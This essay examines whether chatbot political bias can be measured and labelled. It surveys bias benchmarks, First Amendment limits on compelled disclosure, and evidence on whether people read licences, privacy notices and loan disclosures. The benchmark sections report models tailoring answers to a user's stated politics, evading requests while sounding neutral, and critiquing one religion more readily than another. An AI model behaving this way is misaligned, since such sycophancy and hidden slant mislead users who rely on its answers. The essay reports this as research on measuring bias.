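A statement counts as 1 if the model and the party gave the same answer, 0 if they gave opposite answers, and ½ if only one was neutral. The researchers then imagined a parliament in which each party's share of seats depended on how much the model agreed with it. They gave each of the five parties a position based on where it sits in the real chamber: −1 for Die Linke, −0.5 for the SPD, 0 for the Greens, 0.5 for the CDU/CSU and 1 for the AfD. The model's score is the average position of all the seats.

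Suppose a model's imaginary parliament has 100 seats, with 25 each for Die Linke, the SPD and the Greens, 15 for the CDU/CSU and 10 for the AfD. The average is (−25 − 12.5 + 0 + 7.5 + 10) ÷ 100, or −0.2, which puts the model 20% of the way from the centre to the left end.

Every model scored left of centre, from an average of 9% for the smallest to 22% for the largest. Those models are now old, but the method still shows how much a score depends on the scale. Zero is where the Greens sit in the chamber, which few Germans would call the political centre, and the newly elected Bundestag scored well to the right of it. Because only parties with seats count, a model's score could change without any change to the model if a party lost all its seats. The language of the statements also mattered, as one model answered "neutral" to 21 of them in German and to none in English.

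### Matched requests

People more often ask a chatbot to explain a policy or draft a speech than to fill in a questionnaire, and a slant may show up in those tasks as a thin essay or an extra caveat. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests for this with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. One request in a pair might ask for a defence of Republican healthcare policy and the other for a defence of Democratic healthcare policy. A second model grades whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also records whether each answer acknowledges the other side and whether the tested model refused.

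The headline score is essentially the percentage of pairs that the model treated evenly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic ran its own models with a system prompt that tells them to be even-handed but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one, and it warned that such differences might affect the results.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. When Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of them too, the two models agreed on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. The two models' grades differed most for Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The two models differed on whether an evasive answer counts as bias, which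 is a question of definition.

Anthropic still uses the test. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Most of the gain came from requests to write funny stories with a political point or to persuade the user of a position. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%.

The test in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) scores answers singly. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic that run from an angry liberal one to an angry conservative one. The neutral question about the Mexican border asks what role it plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The angriest conservative version starts from the claim that the country is "being invaded". GPT-5 thinking grades each answer and takes off marks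 for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's slant;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side where the user did not ask for that;
- refusing a political question without good reason.

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The worst scores among OpenAI's older models were 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and the GPT-5 models did about 30% better than their predecessors. Even the reference answers OpenAI prepared to illustrate objectivity did not score zero. The models did well on calm questions and worse on angry ones, and angry liberal questions biased their answers more than angry conservative ones did.

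OpenAI also applied the method to real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. On a label, this figure could understate the bias in political answers, because it covers all responses and most people use ChatGPT for things other than politics. If, hypothetically, one response in a hundred touched on politics, the estimate would allow for bias in up to 1% of the political answers.

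Neither company's headline score shows which way a model leans. A model that shortchanged conservatives in one pair out of ten would get 90% on Anthropic's test, and so would a model that shortchanged progressives equally often. The score could help a user who wants to know how evenly a chatbot behaves, but not one who wants to correct for its slant. The companies could probably work out the direction from the same answers, though their headline scores don't report it.

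### Readers' verdicts

Another approach is to have the public judge the slant of models' answers. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship, to 24 models from eight companies. More than 10,000 Americans then compared the answers and made about 180,000 judgments of their slant.

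On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a slant in all eight companies' models, and Democrats perceived one in seven companies' models. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived left slant, four times the size of Google's. Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

This method indicates which way a model leans, and the result is harder to dismiss as a partisan complaint when Democrats also see a tilt to the left. But it measures perception, and Hall concedes that an answer people see as neutral may be factually wrong. The researchers therefore concentrated on questions about values, such as whether to keep the death penalty. Hall also says that surveys of this size cost too much to run regularly. Companies replace their models every few months, so a label based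 on such a survey would often describe a model people had stopped using.

### One model, two labels

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran several tests on the same models, so their results can show what label each test would produce.

They repeated Anthropic's matched requests with GPT-5.5 as the grader. They also wrote their own test, with 50 pairs of subjects such as socialism and capitalism or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. They asked each model to argue that each subject is good, bad, right or wrong, using five phrasings, which made 1,000 pairs of answers. GPT-5.5 compared the tone of the two answers in each pair, looking for 38 techniques such as loaded words and selective caveats, and separately scored how helpful each answer was. The consistency figure averages the tone and helpfulness scores.

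Finally, they made the models choose between pairs of American policy proposals, drawn from a list of 136, and placed the results on a scale where Joe Biden is at −9.4, Tulsi Gabbard at −1.0 and Mitt Romney at +9.5. The politicians' positions are estimates from earlier research, in which a language model simulated their choices.

| Model | Matched requests treated evenly | Consistency on paired subjects | Position on policy choices |
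|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 51.8% | −5.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 57.2% | −8.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 48.4% | +3.0 |

A label for Claude Opus 4.7 could read either "Treated 90% of matched left-wing and right-wing requests evenly" or "Chose policies between those of Joe Biden and Tulsi Gabbard." Both are true because a model can help everyone equally well with their essays and still pick the Democratic option when a tester forces it to choose. A conservative user would find the first label reassuring and would probably take the second as a warning, and a company allowed to choose would print the first.

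How the models compare also depends on the test. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 tie on matched requests, GPT-5.5 does better on consistency, and Claude is nearer the middle on policy. GPT-5.5 graded its own answers in the first two columns, so its lead on consistency is somewhat suspect.

The result depends on the product as well as the model. Phan and colleagues retested Claude with the system prompt that Anthropic uses on its website. The tone score rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4% because the model hedged more with everyone. A company that buys the same model and writes its own system prompt would need a different label.

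In the 2025 survey, the public judged xAI's Grok models the second most left-leaning. Later that year, Grok 4 scored 96% on Anthropic's matched requests. In 2026, Grok 4.3 scored 53% on similar requests and tested right of centre on policy. The versions, set-ups and graders differed, and some of the change may be real, since a company can retrain its model. But a user who had read one of these results for "Grok" would have been misinformed by the time of the next.

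Every test of this kind also depends on its writers' political judgments. Phan and colleagues pair empathy with logic, Whole Foods with Cracker Barrel, and systemic racism with rugged individualism. They also pair Hasan Piker, a left-wing streamer, with Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist. To get a perfect score, a model must treat both members of each pair alike. Many people would say that some of these pairs are not counterparts, and that a model would be right to treat them differently. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias and no consensus on how to measure it.

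### Answers that depend on who asks

The tests so far are based on the assumption that a model's leaning is fixed. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by giving ten models questions on ten disputed topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, and changing one thing at a time.

In one experiment, researchers changed only the politically loaded terms in a question, for example replacing "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants". This reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for the seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2% for the three closed models. Most of the reversals occurred when the model had to choose from five set answers. When it answered in free text, the rates were 9.8% for the open models and 1.2% for the closed ones.

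The closed models varied widely around their average. With set answers, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. Instability therefore depends on the model, and a developer can apparently remove most of the instability in set answers. The free-text figures are less certain than they look, because the rate for open models ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which model graded the answers.

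It may be reasonable for a model to answer the two questions differently, since someone who writes "illegal immigrants" has already made a claim about the people in question. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues accept that the terms are not exact synonyms. This hardly matters for a label, though, because liberal and conservative users do choose different words, and the label would have to describe the answers both groups get.

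Another experiment kept the question the same and varied what the model was told about the user. The researchers invented 2,700 user profiles that differed in political ideology, race, gender, age and education. Stated ideology moved the answers of every model they could analyse towards the user's side, while the other traits made little difference. On a five-point scale, the gap between answers to liberals and answers to conservatives was 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B, which had the largest gap.

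A label that also reported how far a model shifts its answers toward the user's politics would probably need two numbers for this, one for its response to the user's arguments and one for its response to the user's political identity. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 450 policy dilemmas. In some conversations the user argued for a side, and in others the model saw only a description of the kind of voter the user was. Some models gave way mostly to arguments and others mostly to the description, and a model's score on one did not predict its score on the other.

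These studies used short, artificial conversations in which the user's politics were stated outright. Real chatbots may learn a user's politics more gradually, from remembered conversations, and these results don't show whether the shift would then be larger or smaller.

### Averages that hide the leaning

A model's leaning also varies by subject. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 43 models with real legislators, justices and voters by asking the models to vote on 1,221 bills from Congress, decide Supreme Court cases and answer 46 questions from a national voter survey. Most models looked moderate overall, but a single model could be to the left of committed Democrats on one subject and to the right of committed Republicans on another.

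If a model scores −40 on abortion and +40 on gun control, its average is 0. A label based on that average would be "neutral", which would mislead anyone who asked the model about either subject. A model that scored 0 on both would get the same label. Aldahoul and colleagues point out that political scientists have argued for years about whether moderate voters hold middling views on each issue or strong views that average out. A label with a score for each topic would avoid the problem, but with ten topics it would be a table, which belongs in a standing document.

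Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) also conclude, in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, that tests on a single axis are insufficient. They had models judge the slant of news articles. The models often classed neutral articles as left-leaning, and they recognised far-left content 19.2% of the time but far-right content only 2.0%. It isn't obvious whether a model that classes neutral articles as left-leaning should count as leaning left or right, but its judgments would affect what someone read if they used it to choose articles.

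A consistent slant may be too faint to see in any one answer. Phan and colleagues give the example of a speech that "was received well" but "included several controversial claims". Reversing the order of those two facts gives the reader a better opinion of the speaker, though both versions are accurate. Phan and colleagues also asked GPT-5.5 to attack Christianity, and it produced a long list of harms. It refused to make the same blanket attack on Islam, offering a narrower critique of particular laws and movements instead. A user who had asked only one of these questions would have seen nothing odd. Phan and colleagues say this sort of bias is detectable only in aggregate.

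The best argument for telling users something about a chatbot's leaning is that no user will put 1,000 matched questions to it to find out whether its caveats fall mostly on one side. Someone else has to run the test. But users can't check the result against their own experience, so they will have to take the tester's word for it.

### Whether a rough score could still rank models

Supporters of a label can reply that consumers often rely on rough averages. Few drivers get exactly the mileage on the sticker, because it depends on hills, weather and braking, but a car with a better rating will nearly always use less fuel than one with a worse rating. Buyers could similarly use a political score to see which of two models leans further, even though it would not predict any particular answer.

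Some evidence supports this. Phan and colleagues found that their ranking of models stayed the same whichever leading model did the grading. In Anthropic's check, the even-handedness scores given by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. Grok 4.3 came last of the leading models on both of Phan and colleagues' tests of even treatment. A score could probably identify a model as uneven as Grok 4.3, or as Llama 4 was in Anthropic's results.

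But these checks used different graders on the same test. A different test can change the ranking, as it did for Claude and GPT-5.5. More fundamentally, the comparison with cars fails because bad weather raises fuel use for every car and so rarely changes their ranking, whereas a user's politics shift some models' answers much more than others'.

Suppose model A leans 0.2 points left when given no information about the user, and its answers to liberals and conservatives differ by 0.6 points. Model B is neutral without that information, but its answers to the two groups differ by 1.4 points. Both of these differences are within the range that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues measured. If the shifts are symmetrical, a liberal gets answers 0.5 points to the left from A and 0.7 from B, while a conservative gets answers 0.1 points to the right from A and 0.7 from B. A label based on answers given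 without user information would make B look more neutral, even though B gives both users more slanted answers.

A government could end the argument by choosing one official test, as governments have done for car mileage. The test could include questions from liberal and conservative users and report the worst result. This would be a decent measure, and researchers and professional buyers could use it now. But making it official would require officials to decide which subjects are counterparts and where the centre is, which supporters of disclosure hoped to avoid. In the United States, it would also raise a constitutional problem.

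### What a government can make a company say

The First Amendment protects companies from being forced to speak, as well as from being silenced. A law that dictates what someone must say usually faces strict scrutiny, a test most laws fail. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is no broader than that interest requires.

Courts can review required commercial disclosures more leniently under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might owe court costs. The Court let Ohio require him to say so because the rule covered only "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of his service. Such a requirement is allowed if it is reasonably related to preventing deception and is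 not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

The Supreme Court took a narrower view in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had ordered licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which oppose abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. Although the notice was accurate, the court held by five votes to four that *Zauderer* did not cover it, because it concerned the state's services rather than the clinics' own and because abortion is a controversial topic. California had also ordered unlicensed clinics to disclose in their advertisements that they had no licence. The court found this unduly burdensome, noting that a billboard reading "Choose Life" might have to carry a 29-word government statement in as many as 13 languages.

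*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is closer to AI. A California law made large social media companies report to the state on whether and how their rules defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation. California defended the requirement as transparency about companies' existing policies. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the law probably violated the First Amendment. It reasoned that the reports made a company take a position on which controversial content belongs in which category, so they were not commercial speech. The court applied strict scrutiny and ordered the lower court to block those provisions while the case continued.

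The label "This model leans left" would be open to challenge under these rulings. A company could cite several published tests to argue that the statement isn't factual, and could argue even more easily that the subject is controversial. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit rejected a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because scientific bodies disagreed about the risk, and people who study political leaning disagree at least as much.

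A more careful label would name the test, the date and the result. "On the federal paired-question test in June, this model wrote the stronger case for the left-wing side 58% of the time" is a factual statement about an event. The company could still object that the law forces it to endorse the government's idea of what counts as a matching question. A legislature could let the company add an explanation, but a longer notice beside every answer starts to resemble the 29-word notice on the billboard.

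A drafter who fears a lawsuit has a reason to remove the direction of a model's leaning from the label, then its size, and finally any mention of the particular product. That leaves boilerplate, something like "AI models may reflect political bias." This is the safest wording because no company could prove it false and few would bother to sue over it.

This outcome isn't certain. In 2022 the appeals court for Texas relied on *Zauderer* to uphold a state law that made social media platforms publish their moderation policies. The Supreme Court set that judgment aside in 2024 without settling how far *Zauderer* reaches. The government has more freedom when it is the customer. A federal agency that asks a supplier for test results before buying a model isn't forcing anyone to address the public, so the reports in Vought's memo raise a much smaller problem than a consumer label would.

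The FTC's draft statement tries to avoid the problem by targeting misleading claims, which is also the commission's answer to TechFreedom's charge of compelled speech. This is a serious answer because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, and the government has long been able to require sellers to correct false impressions. The FTC also does not need to measure a leaning or choose an official test. It asks only whether a company hid an objective that its customers would have wanted to know about.

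The strength of the answer depends on what the company said. If it advertised a chatbot as politically neutral and secretly told it to favour one party, the commission is in much the same position as Ohio was with Zauderer. The commission's case is weaker if the company promised only good answers and the commission infers a promise to have no political aims. Nearly every AI company promises good answers, so that reading would give nearly all of them something to correct, and TechFreedom's objection would be much stronger.

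The companies would also dispute how their aims are described. A developer that trains its model to avoid stereotypes would probably call this fairness or accuracy, while the FTC might call it ideology. The developer's lawyers would look for a sentence that commits to neither description, such as "We design our models to reflect our values and applicable law." The commission could reject this as too vague to correct anyone's impression. To get a clearer statement, it would have to make the company call its own aims ideological, which is close to what the Ninth Circuit would not let California do.

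## Whether people read disclosures: contract terms and privacy notices

Even an accurate and lawful statement of a model's political leaning can't inform users who don't read it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider would expect almost nobody to read it, because almost nobody reads licences or privacy policies. *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) cites a survey in which 65% of people over 50 said they read privacy policies, but researchers who recorded what people did found far fewer readers.

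### Software licences

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, followed 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence, the contract that sets out what buyers may do with a program and what the seller owes them if it fails.

An earlier version of the paper, by Bakos and colleagues (2009), covers 66 of these companies in more detail. The data came from a panel of American households that let a research firm log every web page they opened in January 2007. The researchers counted anyone who stayed on the licence page for at least one second as a reader. Even so, shoppers opened the licence in only 55 of 120,545 visits to companies that sold software, or 0.05%. Defining shoppers more strictly, for example as people who had started to pay, raised the figure to 0.17% at most.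 The median reader spent 29 seconds on the page, but the average licence was 2,277 words long, which takes most adults eight to ten minutes to read.

Low readership might not matter if sellers feared losing the few people who do read, whom economists call an informed minority. A seller that can't tell readers from non-readers has to offer everybody the same terms, so a few careful shoppers could protect the rest.

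Suppose a company sells a $50 program to 1,000 shoppers and could include a year of technical support for $10 a copy. (Bakos and colleagues estimate that support costs about 20% of a program's price.) Assume that shoppers who read the licence won't buy without support, that everyone else buys anyway, and that the company has no other costs. If it includes support, it keeps $40 on each of 1,000 copies, or $40,000. If it leaves support out and two shoppers read the licence, it sells 998 copies at $50 and keeps $49,900. Support would pay for itself only if at least 200 shoppers read the licence, and only one or two do.

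A chatbot company might need very few people to read its disclosure before an improvement is worth making, because rewriting a system prompt costs almost nothing per user. But a company that moved its model to the right to keep one conservative reader might lose a progressive one.

Shoppers could also have learned about the terms from somebody else. Bakos and colleagues checked 25 popular websites that might discuss licences, including consumer-protection and technology news sites. Across 148,552 visits to the software companies, they found only three shoppers who had opened a page with information about licences. This gives little reason to expect intermediaries to pass disclosures on, although a biased chatbot is more newsworthy than a warranty clause.

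*Will Increased Disclosure Help?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2011) tested whether making licences easier to find leads more shoppers to open them, using the same panel and 81 sellers. Some sellers only linked to the licence somewhere on the site, while others made buyers click "I agree" next to the link before they could pay. The required click raised the share of shoppers who opened the licence by an average of 0.36 percentage points. Shoppers reached the checkout of a company that required the click in 381 visits, and opened the licence in two of them. They all had to confirm that they agreed to the terms, so they can't have skipped the licence because they didn't know it existed.

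Marotta-Wurgler counts 40 licence views in the same 120,545 visits rather than 55, but the difference hardly matters at such low rates. *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* also reports that the few shoppers who did read a licence were equally likely to buy the program however one-sided its terms were. This result weakens the case for disclosure more than the low readership does.

Even a cash reward may not quickly get people to read contract terms. The software company PC Pitstop put a clause in its licence offering a reward to users who read it and got in touch. According to *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, four months passed before anyone claimed the $1,000.

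### The network that asked for a kidney

The licence studies could measure whether people opened a document but not what they missed. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a social network the researchers had invented. Participants could accept the privacy policy without opening it, and 74% did. The terms of service then appeared on everyone's screen. They should have taken at least 15 minutes to read, but participants spent an average of 51 seconds on them, with a median of 14 seconds.

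The terms said that NameDrop would share users' data with the National Security Agency and take their first-born child as payment. Of the participants, 93% accepted the terms and 98% missed these clauses.

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch repeated the exercise with 500 Americans aged 50 and over, who tend to tell pollsters that they worry about privacy. This time the terms required users to give up a kidney or other "redundant organ". In this group, 77.6% skipped the privacy policy and 83.4% accepted the terms. They spent an average of 81 seconds on the terms, a little longer than the first group.

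Participants had less at stake than real customers because they were filling in a survey about a website that did not exist, and the researchers told the older group they could delete their accounts afterwards. But the software shoppers read even less, although they were on real websites and some were about to spend their own money.

In the student study, students who rejected the terms had spent 90 seconds longer on them than those who accepted. Reading the terms may have led them to refuse, or they may have been more cautious people, who tend both to read more and to refuse more.

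Another experiment that Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe, by Steinfeld, suggests that people pay more attention to a privacy policy when it appears on the screen than when they have to click a link to see it. When participants got a checkbox and a link to the policy, almost 80% ticked the box without opening the link. Others saw the 451-word text on the screen and spent close to a minute looking at it, about half the time it would take to read properly.

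### The time it would take

People who skip these documents may be making a sensible choice. McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), worked out how long it would take an American to read the privacy policy of every website they visited, once a year. They took the policies of 75 popular sites, which had a median length of about 2,500 words, and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. From audience figures, they estimated that the average internet user visited 1,462 different sites a year:

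*1,462 sites × 10 minutes ≈ 244 hours a year*

That is about 40 minutes a day, more than half the time the average person then spent online. The researchers estimated a range of 181 to 304 hours a year, mainly because policies differ in length and nobody had measured how many sites people visit in a year, so they had to scale up from monthly and weekly figures. They valued this time at $781 billion a year for the whole country, compared with the roughly $21 billion that American companies spent on online advertising in 2007.

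This argument is weaker for chatbots, because most people use one or two of them, not 1,462. A user could read one statement about political leaning in a minute, but finding it could take longer. McDonald and Cranor also gave 212 people a privacy policy and asked them to find the company's street address, which was always in the last few lines. After dropping implausible responses, they estimated that this took 6.3 minutes. A system card can run to more than a hundred pages, so finding one paragraph about politics could easily take as long, even for somebody who knew it was there.

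### Cookie banners and app labels

If people ignore notices because they take too much time and effort to read, shorter notices should work better. Cookie banners, which ask visitors whether a website may track them, are short notices that most Europeans see every day. In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Christine Utz and colleagues varied the banner on a German website and recorded the choices of more than 80,000 visitors. More visitors responded when the banner was at the lower left of the screen. They were more willing to accept tracking when they had a yes-or-no choice than when they had to approve each category or company separately. Designs that steered visitors towards one answer had a large effect on what they chose.

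Visitors respond to banners, but their answers depend heavily on the layout. Someone who clicks "accept" may only want the banner to go away, so a regulator that counted clicks on a political-leaning notice could mistake dismissals for informed consent.

Since December 2020, Apple has required each app's page in its store to show a privacy label, which the developer fills in. Shikun Zhang and colleagues interviewed 24 iPhone users for *How Usable Are iOS App Privacy Labels?* (2022) and found that unfamiliar terms and a confusing structure led people to misunderstand the labels. Konrad Kollnig and colleagues examined the code of iPhone apps for *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022) and found tracking software in most of the apps whose labels said they collected no data. This makes the labels hard to trust, although the presence of such software does not prove that an app collected anything.

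An outside certifier does not necessarily solve this. TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites, required its customers to meet only basic standards. McDonald and Cranor cite a study that found that sites with the seal typically had less protective privacy policies than sites without it.

A developer that wrote its own political label could likewise pick a test that favored its model, and users would find this harder to detect than tracking code.

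### A rating that shoppers used

One experiment clearly goes against the general pattern. In *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* (2007, later a 2011 journal article), Tsai, Egelman and colleagues put a privacy rating beside each shop in a page of search results. The rating was a row of four boxes, with more green boxes for a better privacy policy. A computer worked out the rating from a machine-readable version of the policy, so shoppers did not have to read the policy itself.

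The researchers brought people from the Pittsburgh area into a laboratory and paid them $45 each. Participants had to buy a pack of batteries and a vibrator with their own credit cards. Each item cost about $15. They could keep both items and any leftover money, so choosing a more expensive shop left them with less. The researchers picked the vibrator because an earlier survey suggested that people would worry about who knew they had bought one.

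The cheapest shop was first in the results and had no rating. The next three had progressively higher prices and better ratings. Buying from a shop with four green boxes cost an extra 54 to 69 cents for the batteries and $1.18 to $1.46 for the vibrator.

One group saw the results without boxes. A second saw green boxes and was told they rated each site's accessibility for people with impaired vision, which participants had said made almost no difference to where they shopped. A third saw the same boxes and was told they rated privacy.

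| | No boxes | Accessibility boxes | Privacy boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought batteries from a shop with a rating | 11% | 25% | 79% |
| Bought the vibrator from a shop with a rating | 16% | 28% | 67% |

People who saw the privacy ratings paid about 60 cents more per item, on average, than people who saw no boxes. The accessibility boxes made no significant difference, so participants were responding to a rating of something they cared about rather than to an attractive green symbol.

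The effect is large, but the experiment was small, with only 48 complete responses, and the conditions were favourable. Tsai and colleagues screened out the 12.5% of volunteers who saw little or no privacy risk in online shopping. They also chose shops that participants would not know, so a familiar name could not outweigh the rating. A printed key explaining the boxes lay on the desk throughout. Everyone shopped in a single session, so they had little time to get used to the boxes and stop noticing them.

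These conditions explain only part of the contrast with the licences. The rating appeared while people were still choosing a shop. It used the same scale for every rated shop, so three green boxes meant the same thing throughout the list. A better-rated shop selling the same batteries for a few cents more was listed one line further down. A software buyer who disliked a licence would have had to find another program that did the same job, then read its licence as well.

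The experiment also had a longer notice, a plain-language privacy report one click away from each rating. In the privacy group, 92% noticed the boxes but only 32% read a report, even though these participants cared about privacy and the reports were readable. Still, 32% is very high compared with the share of people who read software licences.

### Getting used to a warning

A label that works on the first day may stop working by the third week because users get used to it. This is habituation, a decline in people's response to something repeated. It can happen even if they never decide to ignore it, as when people who live near a railway line stop noticing the trains.

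In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Anthony Vance and colleagues measured how people respond to repeated warnings. In their first experiment, they showed participants computer security warnings over a five-day working week while scanning their brains and tracking their eyes. Attention fell as the warnings repeated and recovered only partly between days. In the second, people installed apps on their phones over three weeks and saw warnings about what each app could access. They heeded the warnings substantially less over time. In both experiments, warnings whose appearance kept changing lost much less of their effect.

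A chatbot label would appear far more often. Someone who starts five conversations a day would see it about 150 times a month, usually above a question unrelated to politics, such as one about cooking or homework. A company could vary the label's colour and wording to keep people's attention, but it would have little reason to, and the changes would probably irritate users.

Showing the label less often would be better. *The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* proposes requiring sellers to put terms that are worse than consumers expect in a warning box with a standard government border. To prevent overuse, sellers could not put ordinary or generous terms in the box, and they would have to list the terms inside it in order of importance. The equivalent for a chatbot would be a notice that appears only with political answers, and perhaps only for models that lean further than users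 expect. Such a rule would demand less of people's attention, but someone would have to decide which answers are political and how far a model must lean to require a notice.

### A system card or the chat window

A paragraph in a system card is much like a software licence. To read it, a user must know that it exists, open a long document and find the right page, usually after choosing the product. If a chatbot has a million users and they behave like the software shoppers, 1,000 or 2,000 will open the card. If half of those understand the paragraph and a fifth of those act on it, it will change the behaviour of 100 to 200 people. Users may care more about politics than about warranty terms, so the real figure could be several times higher, but it would still be a tiny share of the million users.

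An unread disclosure might also do some harm. Tsai and colleagues cite a survey in which most Americans who had seen privacy policies on popular websites thought that a link to one meant the site protected their data. A link marked "political neutrality" could reassure people in the same way, whatever the linked document contained. *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) found across four studies that fine print people had not read when they signed still disadvantaged them when they later discovered a deception. Similarly, a user who later noticed a political slant might be less inclined to complain if the company could point to a disclosure in its fine print.

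This evidence counts against a law that treats publishing a system card as informing the public, but not against a card written for researchers, who have a professional reason to open it and know where to look.

Users would see a label in the chat window. Steinfeld's participants looked at text that was already on the screen, and nearly all of Tsai's noticed the privacy rating boxes. But the label would be harder to act on than the privacy rating, because it would appear after the user had picked a chatbot, with no rival beside it and probably no common scale. Users would also quickly get used to the label and pay less attention to it.

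A rating shown where people choose a model would most closely match the shopping experiment. App stores could show one next to the download button. Some services already let users pick from a menu of several companies' models, where they could compare ratings on one scale and switch with a click. But Tsai's shoppers all had reason to prefer more green boxes, while chatbot users may not agree on which score is best.

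## Whether readers decide differently: loans, credit cards and financial advice

People can notice and understand a disclosure without changing what they do. The shoppers in Tsai and colleagues' study acted on the privacy ratings they saw, but that was a small laboratory experiment. Researchers in consumer finance have run much larger tests on people borrowing real money. American lenders have had to disclose the cost of credit since 1968, and their records show what customers did after seeing it.

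### The price of a payday loan

A payday lender lends cash until the borrower's next payday and charges a fee of $15 to $17 for every $100. This is an annual rate of more than 400%, which the lender must already disclose. Bertrand and Morse (2011), in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, tested whether explaining the cost better would change what borrowers do. In 2008 they persuaded a national chain to hand out the cash in envelopes printed with different messages at 77 stores in 11 states. The message varied at random by store and day, and some customers got the chain's ordinary envelope.

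One message gave the cost in dollars. Borrowing $300 from a payday lender costs $45 for two weeks and $270 for three months, while the same debt on a credit card costs $2.50 and $15 for the same periods. Another compared annual rates, 443% for the payday loan and 16% for the credit card. The last showed how many times people typically renew a payday loan before paying it off.

Only the dollar message had a consistently clear effect on whether people borrowed again. Over nearly four months, borrowers who received the ordinary envelope took out a loan in 54% of their pay periods. The dollar message lowered this by 5.9 percentage points, or 11%. It also cut the average amount borrowed per pay period by $55, or 23%. The effect seemed to grow after the first pay period, perhaps because people needed time to save enough to clear the debt.

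The envelope probably corrected a mistake by borrowers who knew the fee for one pay period but had not added up the fees over a longer loan. In a phone survey that reached 185 of the borrowers, most of those who estimated the cost of a $300 loan over three months gave the cost for a single pay period.

The result has limits. Only about a fifth of the borrowers the chain approached agreed to take part. Bertrand and Morse had data from only one lender, so they would have missed any loans taken elsewhere, although the dollar message worked about as well where that lender had few or no competitors. *Disclosure 2.5* (2013), a post on the blog Credit Slips, adds that the experiment held the lender's behaviour fixed. A lender that was losing a tenth of its loans because of a message on an envelope would presumably respond. Most borrowers kept borrowing, and Bertrand and Morse don't know whether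 the message was too weak to sway them or they had good reasons to take the loan.

A political score is more like the annual rate than the dollar cost, because readers have to work out what it means. A label modelled on the successful envelope would show how three months of slanted answers affect a user's opinions, but no company could state that as confidently as a lender can state a fee of $270.

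### A notice and a fee limit in the same law

The Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure Act of 2009 required a new notice on US credit card bills and restricted the fees that banks could charge. *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, 2015) measured the effects of both changes with data on 160 million accounts at the eight largest banks. The act covered consumer cards but not small-business cards, so the researchers used the business cards to estimate what would have happened to consumer cards without it.

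The notice showed how long a customer would take to clear the balance by paying only the minimum, and what that would cost. It also gave the monthly payment that would clear the balance in three years. The share of customers who paid roughly the three-year amount rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3%.

Agarwal and colleagues couldn't tell whether these customers would otherwise have paid more or less, so they calculated the most that the notice could have saved. They assumed that everyone who moved to the three-year amount would otherwise have paid nothing that month. Each of those customers would then save $24 a year in interest:

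*0.4% of accounts × $24 ÷ $1,251 average balance ≈ 0.0076% of balances*

On total American card debt of $744 billion, that is about $57 million a year.

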